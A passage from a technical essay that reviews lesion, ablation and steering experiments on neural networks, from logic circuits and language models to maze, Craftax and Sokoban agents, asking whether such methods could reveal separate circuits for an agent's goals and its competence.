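The study uses a lenient criterion for a double dissociation. Malharin and colleagues counted two patients as showing opposite patterns if one had a larger error on concrete words and the other on abstract words, even though performance on both kinds of word had usually worsened. Some of these differences may be too small to matter. The measure of distance may also make concrete words look worse. A network that activated no features would be further from the meaning of a concrete word than from that of an abstract word, because concrete words have more features. This might explain part of the effect of recurrent damage, but not why damage to the other connections usually affected abstract words more.

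### Real modules that lesions fail to reveal

Lesions can also mislead researchers about a system that does have modules. Chater and Ganis demonstrated this with a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one binary digit in a computer's memory. In the repetition task, the circuit passes each incoming digit to its output. In the rehearsal task, it ignores new digits and keeps producing the last one it accepted. The circuit has seven logic gates, simple components that combine binary signals. Some gates control whether a new digit gets in, others hold the current digit in a loop, and both tasks use both groups.

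Chater and Ganis worked out the effect of damaging the wires and gates one at a time. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both. The circuit has no module for repetition, no module for rehearsal and no switch that selects between them, although these results naturally suggest all three. The results even seem to rule out the correct description, because one might expect damage to either real group of gates to disrupt both tasks.

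One reason is that different faults make a gate compute different things. An AND gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Chater and Ganis considered faults that made it always output 0, always output 1, or copy one of its inputs, and these had very different effects on the two tasks. Similarly, setting part of a neural network to zero may have a different effect from setting it to its average activity. If a dissociation appears with only one of these methods, it may reflect the kind of damage more than the function of the part.

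A much larger system presents similar difficulties. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that was used in early home computers. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game.

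Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that one of these was the Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as helping to add binary digits, and one game may happen to need a transistor that the others do not. The processor plays Donkey Kong because of the program in its memory, which the lesions did not change. A network's goal could similarly depend on information that the network receives or stores while it runs. Disabling its units one by one might then interrupt its pursuit of the goal without showing what had set that goal.

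Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been doing something simpler, such as repeating one arithmetic operation. A whole game uses too many operations at once. This is another reason to record an agent's first turn at a fork as well as whether it completes the level.

Random lesions may also fail to reveal modules that exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network that does arithmetic, with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. If a lesion removes 40 of these 400 units at random, the probability that it leaves the division module intact is about 1 in 200,000. Nearly every lesion of this size would damage both modules, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had none. The problem is less severe in a brain if neurons with the same function are close together, because an injury to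 one area can then damage one module and spare the other.

### Lesions in a study of goals

Random lesions across a whole network are thus a poor way to find a goal circuit, but they are needed to judge whether damaging a suspected one has an unusual effect. An experimenter could disable random parts of the suspected goal and competence circuits, and equally many units elsewhere, at several levels of damage, and record how each lesion changes what the agent pursues and how skilled it is. The lesions elsewhere would show how often each pattern of changes arises by chance.

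The experimenter should also choose the suspected circuits before seeing the effects of damaging them. Otherwise, the two most striking lesions out of a thousand could easily be the extremes of a single bell curve of effects, rather than evidence of two separate circuits. The CoinRun edits described earlier are less vulnerable to this criticism, but they were all made to one trained network. Another training run might divide the functions differently or put the same functions in different units, so the experimenter would need to locate the circuits again in each of several networks.

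Comparing agents trained in different ways would not be enough to test for separate circuits. McClelland and Lupyan trained copies of one past-tense network under two kinds of impairment. A copy that lost 80% of its connections before training got 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of exceptions. Another copy kept all its connections, but the regular ending was missing from 60% of its training examples, and it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. Similarly, an agent trained with misleading rewards might pursue the wrong goal skilfully, while one with too few units might pursue the right goal badly. That contrast would show that training can affect goals and skill separately, but not that a trained network keeps them in separate places.

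The statistics should treat lesions and training runs as the separate cases, not the thousands of levels each damaged agent plays, because one fault can affect many results at once, as the random-weight networks showed. Each lesion can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the change in the agent's preference on one axis and the change in its skill on the other. If the circuits are separate, then in every training run, lesions to the goal circuit should mainly change preference and lesions to the competence circuit should mainly change skill. If goals and skill depend on the same circuitry, the two sets of points should largely overlap, though a researcher could still pick out two lesions that looked like a double dissociation.

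## Ablation of abilities in large language models, and how it misleads

Large language models are a harder test for lesion methods than small networks, because nobody knows their internal structure in advance. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It consists of a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. Every head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components take their input from it.

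Nearly all the ablation experiments on these models compare one ability with another, such as recalling facts and reasoning, so they provide neither half of a double dissociation between goal and competence. But anyone looking for a goal circuit in a language model would use the same methods and could make the same mistakes.

### Recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, reported what looks like a clear double dissociation. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. A typical recall question asked for the capital of France. A simple reasoning question stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. Harder reasoning questions, taken from the International Linguistics Olympiad and similar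 collections, required the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences.

The researchers recorded the model's activity at the last token of each question and looked for components that behaved differently on recall and reasoning questions. They classed 239 attention heads as specialized for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 as mixed. About a third of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks were also strongly selective for one kind of question. The researchers then disabled the components linked to each ability and compared the results with those of a random ablation of equal size.

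| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

Each lesion harms the ability it targets far more than the other lesion does, so the results have the cross-over form, and the random ablation suggests that damage of this size is not harmful in itself. But with only 30 questions for each ability, one question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the two large losses amount to no more than four or five questions each. Fartale and colleagues do not describe a separate set of questions for testing the lesions, so they may have used the same 60 questions to choose the components and measure the damage.

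The paper also leaves unclear where the two abilities are located. Its text places recall in the early layers and reasoning in layers 17 to 27. But its table of consistently specialized layers lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and includes layers 17, 19 and 25 among those for recall. The abstract describes the same pattern in three families of models, but the experiments used one Qwen model, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral models for future work.

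Even a larger and more consistent result would be hard to interpret, because a Chickasaw puzzle differs from a question about Paris in more than the reasoning it requires. For example, some of the "reasoning" components might handle unfamiliar words.

### Selective damage to shared machinery

A cross-over can be much stronger and still not involve separate parts. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, produced one in Pythia-410M, a small language model. A layer's activity at one token is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. In the model's middle layers, Vardhan and Teja changed either the direction or the length. To keep the comparison fair, they moved the tip of the arrow by the same distance $\delta$ each time. For an arrow $h$, this means multiplying its length by $\alpha$ or turning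 it through an angle $\theta$, where

$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\|h\|} \qquad \theta = \arccos\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right)$$

If the arrow has a length of 20 and the distance is 5, the arrow becomes 25% longer or shorter, or turns by about 14 degrees.

At a distance of 5, changing the direction of the arrows cut the probability that the model gave to the correct next token by a factor of about 43 on average, while changing their length cut it by a factor of about 2. Changing the length did more damage to grammar, however. The intact model preferred the grammatical member of a pair, such as "The dogs run" over "The dogs runs", in 89.5% of pairs. This fell to 87.9% after the change in direction and to 69.1% after the change in length.

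This is both a reversed association and a cross-over. But direction and length are properties of the same units in the same layers, so one can't be removed without the other. As with the two learning rates described earlier, the two things that varied were not separate parts.

The two kinds of damage also overlapped in how they spread. Restoring the model's normal attention patterns undid 28.4% of the harm that turning did to its predictions and 15.2% of the harm from changing length. Restoring the steps that rescale activity between components undid 13.7% of the harm from turning and 29.9% of the harm from changing length. The two kinds of damage matched in size only temporarily. By the last layer, the turned arrows were more than three times as far from their normal positions as the arrows whose length was changed. Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models that rescale activity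 by another method, so the result does not hold for all language models.

Other researchers have borrowed their tests from neurology. Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that make a model produce each kind of speech when it tells the story of Cinderella or explains how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

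The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. They then disabled each attention head separately and ranked the heads by how much the model's answer came to resemble the target type of aphasia. Next, they disabled heads cumulatively from the top of the ranking until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%, then restored any heads they hadn't needed to disable. The method produced Broca-like speech in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and Wernicke-like speech in 17.

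For the same model and task, however, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller of the two lesions were also in the other, and the total overlap was three times what chance would predict. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. On other prompts, the damaged models still had trouble with language, but they showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. Someone who had seen only the Cinderella stories might have concluded that grammar and meaning depend on separate circuits.

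Steering was better than lesions at producing a type that carried over to new prompts. The researchers took the average difference between a model's activity on patients' transcripts and its activity on those of healthy speakers, then added this pattern to the model's activity as it wrote. In the models where they compared the methods, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers to new prompts, but in only 1 of 139 answers after lesions. The Broca and Wernicke patterns were very similar, with a typical cosine similarity between 0.79 and 0.90 (1 would mean the same direction), so a small difference between them seems to have determined the type.

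In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set between 25% and 100% of the weights to zero in one component of one layer at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. An automatic scorer checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to feed-forward blocks led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. The contrast was reliable but small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage, and the overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points.

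Earlier studies had reported that damaged language models reproduce human types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblances when they looked for them, but the differences were much larger. The models got stuck in repetitive loops in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% for people, and had difficulty finding words in only 0.3%, compared with 22.2% for people.

### What to put in place of the missing part

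An ablation has to replace a component's activity with something, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect of ablating a component $A$ of a model $M$ as

$$\Delta(M,A) = P(M_{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

where $M_{\setminus A}$ is the ablated model and $P$ is the average loss, which measures how far the outputs on a task differ from those of the intact model. A large $\Delta$ suggests that the component is important for the task.

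Li and Janson point out that the damage from ablation can have two sources. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the current input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value itself misleads the rest of the model. Suppose a unit's activity is 12 after a plural noun and 8 after a singular one. Setting it to zero is meant to remove the information about number, but zero could act as an extremely strong signal for a singular noun, or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

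The ideal replacement would cause no spoofing. Li and Janson approximate it by searching for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\, L\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M_A(X,a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ when the component has the value $a$, $L$ is the loss, and $D$ is the set of inputs for the task. A constant carries no information about the current input, so any extra damage from using zero, the mean or the activity on a random input must come from spoofing.

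They compared these methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "John". They also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on a matched sentence with different names. The table shows the optimal effect as a share of each method's effect, for the median component, and how closely each method's ranking of the components agreed with that of counterfactual ablation.

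| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean activity on the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activity on a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Activity on a matched sentence | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Zero ablation exaggerated the importance of a typical component about ninefold. It doesn't always mislead that much. Roll and colleagues got similar symptom profiles whether they replaced weights with zero or with their average. The safest course is to repeat an ablation with several replacement values.

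A matched input is often a good choice when researchers can construct one. For an agent at a fork, it could be the same level with the coin and the exit swapped. The optimal constant is more general, but the best constant for one task may not be the best for another. If a researcher fitted it separately for each task, the two measurements would come from different lesions, which is a problem for a double dissociation. Fitting one constant to both tasks together would avoid this.

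### The dispute over a "language network"

Some areas of the human brain respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words, and many neuroscientists believe that these areas specialize in language and take little part in reasoning or mathematics. In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a similar network in language models by choosing the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of nonsense words. Setting these neurons to zero damaged the models' performance, and the neurons' activity predicted recordings from human brains better than the activity of random neurons. The researchers concluded that the neurons formed a language network.

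Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, reject this inference. Language models contain a few outlier neurons whose activity can be 20 times that of others in the same layer. Their activity is likely to differ greatly between any two sets of inputs, so the selection method would tend to pick them. Merely recording their activity less precisely can ruin a model, so setting them to zero may ruin it even if they have nothing to do with language.

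This alternative explanation is plausible, but Hanna and colleagues do not report an ablation that tests it, and it doesn't by itself explain the match with brain recordings. A better experiment would compare the selected neurons with others that were just as active, since random neurons would include few outliers. It would also replace the ablated neurons' activity with a value less disruptive than zero, and check that abilities unrelated to language remained intact.

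Hanna and colleagues asked whether models separate formal abilities, such as grammar and word forms, from functional ones, such as knowing facts and keeping track of objects. For each task, they looked for a circuit that could perform it almost on its own, rather than for parts whose removal impaired performance. They studied five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, mainly on five formal and five functional tasks.

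In one task, the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The researchers ran the model on this phrase, but gave every connection outside the proposed circuit the activity it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are" to "is", the circuit must have carried the necessary information. They measured its success by faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

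Here $m$ is the intact model's performance, $m_C$ its performance when only the circuit receives the correct activity, and $m_\emptyset$ its performance when no part of the model does. For each task they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections, and one for remembering the colours of objects contained 3%.

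The circuits for formal tasks shared few connections, although they should have overlapped heavily if a model had a single network for formal language. Of all the connections in a pair of circuits, the median share that belonged to both was 15% for two formal circuits and 11% for a formal circuit and a functional one. All the circuits included every feed-forward block, so damage to any of these blocks could affect both kinds of task.

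The results were different when Hanna and colleagues tested how well each circuit could perform other tasks. They consider this a fair measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between tasks of different kinds. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections. Still, a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so the evidence points to a partial separation at most. It also doesn't show that a lesion could remove one kind of ability and leave the other intact.

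### Compensation and dormant pathways

Ablation can also make a part of a network seem less important than it is, because later parts may partly compensate for its loss during the same computation. This is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, after finding that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so could prepare a network for missing parts.

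Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. One cause was the final rescaling of the residual stream, which can amplify what remains if ablating a head makes the stream smaller.

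Self-repair could create a false dissociation. If two abilities both depend on a head, but other components can compensate for its loss in only one of them, ablating the head will impair only the other. Researchers can check for this by comparing the head's direct contribution to the output with how much the final answer changes after ablation. If the answer changes much less than the direct contribution would predict, other components have probably compensated. Disabling several components together can also help. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, but symptoms returned when they damaged several layers at once. This could be due to self-repair or to redundant layers.

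An intervention can also activate pathways that the intact model never uses. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up network that assigns inputs to class A or class B. Three units feed into a score, and a positive score means A. Normally an input from A activates the first or second unit, an input from B activates none of them, and the third unit is never active.

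Suppose a researcher calculates the average difference between the network's activity on A and on B, then adds this difference while the network processes an input from B. The network now answers "A", but for one of the two B inputs in the example, the entire score comes from the third unit, a route that no natural input uses. The answer therefore does not show that the researcher has found how the network recognizes A.

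Such a change can also remain hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the altered network gives the expected answer in some contexts but chooses a third class, C, in others where the original network would not. Similarly, a lesion might seem to give an agent a new goal on the levels tested, through a pathway the intact agent never uses, but have quite different effects elsewhere.

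Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods all pushed the activity of real networks outside its normal range. This is often harmless, for example when the next layer ignores the changed part of the activity. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activity from its normal range, and testing the intervention in many contexts. They also trained one method to produce more natural activity without losing accuracy. That lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because even a small departure can activate a dormant pathway.

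### Several circuits for one behaviour

Anyone searching for the goal circuit assumes that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this kind of assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested every possible circuit in it by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

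Méloux and colleagues could also interpret an average circuit in more than 500 ways by matching the activity of its units to simple logical operations. As the hidden layers of the networks they trained increased from two units each to five, the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

They could not count every circuit in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Training small networks on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than the XOR network, but nobody has shown that the ambiguity disappears.

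Many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if it isn't unique. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem in lesion experiments. An engineer who found a circuit sufficient to make an agent pursue coins might disable it and find that the agent still pursued them, because another circuit was also sufficient. The engineer would need to show both that the circuit can sustain the pursuit alone and that the pursuit stops when the circuit is disabled. Repeating the search from different starting points would help to reveal alternative circuits.

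### Choosing which units to disable

A large model has so many units that some will appear specialized by chance. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for single neurons that responded to one concept, such as Paris. They measured the gap between each neuron's responses to the concept and its responses to other material, in units of the responses' typical spread. In one model, the gap was about 6 on the sentences used to choose the neurons, but only about 2 on new sentences. For several concepts, the chosen neurons did worse on new sentences than a baseline built from meaningless pseudo-concepts.

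The remedy is to choose units using one set of examples and test them on another. Wu and colleagues did this in an audit of 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One experiment tested for a double dissociation between Chinese and English. They ranked neurons by importance for each language using 32 sentences, set the highest-ranked ones to zero, and measured the increase in loss on 12 other sentences in each language. A lesion counted as selective if it raised loss significantly more in the language its neurons were chosen for than in the other.

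Lesions aimed at Chinese were selective in all 17 models. Lesions aimed at English had selectivity indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them, so only five models showed a full double dissociation. This asymmetry could mislead readers into concluding that Chinese has its own machinery in these models, while English depends on parts used for everything.

That conclusion depends on how one measures a neuron's importance. Wu and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activity by the sensitivity of the loss to that activity, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the prediction. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by how much more active each neuron was for one language than for the other.

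| Measure of importance | Models tested | Chinese lesion selective | English lesion selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the loss | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Difference in activity | 9 | 7 | 7 |

By the second measure, English was as easy to damage selectively as Chinese. The measures can give different results because a neuron may be very active for a language without affecting the model's predictions much. Researchers looking for a goal circuit would also have to choose between these measures, because the units that become active when a coin appears may not be the ones that make an agent turn towards it.

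Wu and colleagues also added the selectivity of the two lesions in each model and found a positive total in all 17. This is weaker evidence of separate machinery than it seems, because the total can be positive even when both lesions harm the same language more. In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimates were 8.8 for the Chinese lesion and −4.2 for the English one, which would mean that both harmed Chinese more, though the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A single resource could produce this result if Chinese depended on it more heavily and the Chinese lesion removed more of it. The cross-over test would avoid this problem by comparing the two lesions directly on each language.

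The experiment used only twelve test sentences, and Wu and colleagues say that larger sets and replacement by the mean would make the results more convincing. They conclude that most models contain some structure specific to a language, but that the language favoured depends on the method.

### How ablation differs from brain injury

An ablation is reversible and far more precise than a brain injury. A stroke damages whatever tissue depends on the blocked artery, whereas an ablation can remove one attention head and leave its neighbours untouched. If a model always picks its most probable next token, the same ablation will also give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Repeating the run then provides no new evidence, so researchers need to vary the prompts and the models.

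Setting a unit's activity to zero can also be more abnormal for a language model than losing a neuron is for a brain. Healthy neurons are often silent, so the cells that receive their signals can usually function when those signals stop. Hanna and colleagues note that the activity of a language model's units is seldom zero.

The biggest difference from brain injury is that an ablated network has no chance to relearn. Doctors often test patients weeks or years after an injury, when the brain may have reorganized and the patient may have found new ways to do things. Researchers test an ablated network immediately, with its weights fixed. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated one, involves no learning and happens anew with each input. A deficit therefore can't result from later reorganization, which was one of Shallice's worries about patients. But the lack of relearning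 may also make a component look more essential than it is, if the rest of the network could learn to do without it after a little training.

These differences may partly explain why artificial aphasias look so unlike human ones. In samples that speech-language specialists had examined, Roll and colleagues found that 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in human texts, but only three did in texts from language models. They infer that human aphasias depend on how the brain is organized, rather than being the general result of damage to a language system.

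Briefly retraining the damaged network, suggested earlier as a test of ability, would also give it a chance to recover. The results would be harder to interpret after a suspected goal lesion, because retraining an agent with the original reward would teach it the original goal again. Researchers could avoid this by retraining the agent only to predict what it will see next, without any reward, and then observing which way it turns at the fork.

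## Interventions on goals in agents that navigate and play games

An agent's choice at each fork in a maze shows where it is heading, so experiments on such agents can come closer to testing for a goal circuit than comparisons of two abilities in a language model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), one of the most detailed studies, uses a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, and reaching it earned the agent 10 points and ended the run. The study examined how the network behaves when the cheese can be anywhere in the maze.

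The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each square, and in many mazes the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork. In 5,239 such mazes, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome 82% of the time from three distances: from the fork to the cheese along the corridors, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the cheese to the corner in a straight line. Straight-line distance wouldn't help an agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly, because it can't walk through walls. The agent therefore seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close, although the researchers are less sure of this effect than of the effect of distance along the corridors. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that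 the maze affects which one it pursues.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels' activity with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which the activity moved with the cheese.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the activity of all 11 with activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In tests on 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most probable move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

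A second test, described in an appendix, gives weaker support. The researchers made similar replacements in 30 mazes and measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities over all open squares.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

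All the changes are small, perhaps because the best move at most squares is the same wherever the cheese is. But about 70% of the effect of replacing the cheese-tracking channels remained when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's moves in general. If so, disabling these channels would remove more than information about the cheese's location.

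### Changing one number

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting a point in channel 55, a cheese-tracking channel, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This edit can't send the agent just anywhere. It works less well for targets far from the route between the agent's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. In some mazes it did not change the agent's most probable route at all. To measure its effect, the researchers removed the cheese and gave each target square a score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to it:

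$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of moves on the route, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move $a_i$ at square $s_i$. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and smaller edits to all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. If the agent had a 0.647 probability of making the correct move at every square, it would complete a ten-move route without a mistake about 1.3% of the time, though it might still get there after a detour.

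Putting real cheese on the target square produced higher scores than either edit. The network must therefore have other ways to track the cheese, so an agent without the 11 channels would probably still pursue it to some extent.

### A goal or a location?

The 11 channels might hold the agent's goal, or they might hold only the perceived location of the cheese, while the tendency to approach cheese depends on other parts of the network. In the second case, the edit to channel 55 changes where the agent perceives the cheese to be and leaves its tendency to approach cheese intact.

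Most of the evidence favours the second interpretation. Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". In 100 mazes, they subtracted this vector from the network's activity as the agent moved. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, as expected after a goal lesion. But an appendix shows that it usually behaved just as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the maze. Removing the agent's interest in cheese should also work wherever the cheese is, but a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

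The comparison isn't exact, since subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects in a few mazes. Adding the vector made no difference, although one might expect it to make the agent seek cheese more.

The agent's attraction to the corner is harder to explain this way, because no object marks the corner. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that its corridors extended further into the top-right corner, and subtracted the network's activity in the original maze from its activity in the altered one. Adding this difference to the network's activity drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. The researchers suggest that the network tracks how important it is to reach the corner. However, the two mazes differed only in their corridors, so the added activity may just have made the network respond as if there were a path to the corner.

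For a plan like Wentworth's, which aims to redirect a network's search, it may not matter whether the channels hold a goal or a location. If the agent goes wherever a channel marks, an engineer can redirect it by changing the marked location. But these edits changed only where the agent looked for cheese, and the results don't show that a similar edit could make it pursue something else.

An extra input like the one suggested earlier for testing outcome devaluation could help decide between the two interpretations. If the input showed during training whether the cheese would earn or lose points, a channel that held only the cheese's location would respond to the cheese in both cases, while a goal channel's activity should depend on the input.

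Mini and colleagues did not measure navigation skill separately from the agent's choice of destination. In their examples, the agent still finds its way through the corridors after an edit, so the edit did not destroy this skill. But the path score falls whether the agent heads somewhere else or takes wrong turns on the way. The agent scored higher with real cheese on the same squares, so an inability to reach them can't fully explain why the edits were less effective. A better test would record where the agent ended up after an edit, count its wrong turns on the way there, and compare that count with the intact agent's on routes of the same length.

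### Transferring a new objective

In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush looked for a goal that could be changed in an agent with a wider range of skills. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million weights. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which the player tries to survive, fights monsters, gathers materials and makes tools. Many of the game's objectives require the same skills.

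Bush first trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read specific information from a network's activity. The probes predicted what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or make. They were accurate, but no more so than probes that saw only the raw observation. The observation can be enough to guess the next action, for example when a player without wood is standing beside a tree. Bush concluded that the agent does not explicitly represent these goals.

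The comparison between probes doesn't establish this on its own, because a network could represent a goal that an observer could also guess from the screen. Stronger evidence comes from Bush's attempt to steer the agent. Adding the probes' learned patterns to the agent's activity did not make it pursue different goals.

Changing the weights was more successful. Bush trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. Bush then transferred only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new objective as the retrained copy. Repeating the training with the same reward changed many of the same weights. When Bush transferred the weights for two objectives together, the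 agent mostly pursued both.

Bush interprets these weights as parts of reflexes that serve particular goals, rather than as the agent's goal circuit. On this reading, the agent has learned immediate associations, such as approaching coal when it sees some, and retraining strengthens some of them relative to others. Bush found no single set of weights that could direct the agent to any objective, and no sign of long-term planning that could serve a new one. Strengthening one reflex among several could therefore look like changing a goal.

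Bush measured how much of the new reward the agent earned, which depends on its skill as well as on what it pursues. The transferred weights might make an agent better at killing cows as well as more likely to try. Coal offers a partial check, because an agent can mine it only if it can still make a stone pickaxe. It would also help to know how well the agent still performed on its original objectives, and whether a retrained copy would lose its new objective but keep its skills if the same weights were reset to their original values.

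### Damaging a planner

The puzzle game Sokoban is a good setting in which to look for a lesion that impairs competence, because it depends heavily on planning. The player has to push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. A recurrent network carries some of its activity over from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues (2025) had used probes to find a plan of future moves in the network's activity. Taufeeque and colleagues found that individual channels hold this plan. For example, one channel is active at squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right.

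The network builds a plan by spreading activity forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and removes that route from the plan. If a box has two possible routes, the more active one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

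They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold the plan. They then erased the activity that selected channels had carried over from the previous step.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The difference between the last two rows shows that the number of channels doesn't explain the result. But the other channels may matter more than their small effect suggests. They include the ones that mark where boxes have to go, and the network can restore that information from the screen as soon as the researchers erase it, more easily than it can restore a long plan.

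The researchers also improved the agent's planning by multiplying its plan-extending connections by 1.4. The agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. An earlier study gave the network longer to plan by showing it the first view of a level ten times, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. Both changes seem to affect competence but not the goal.

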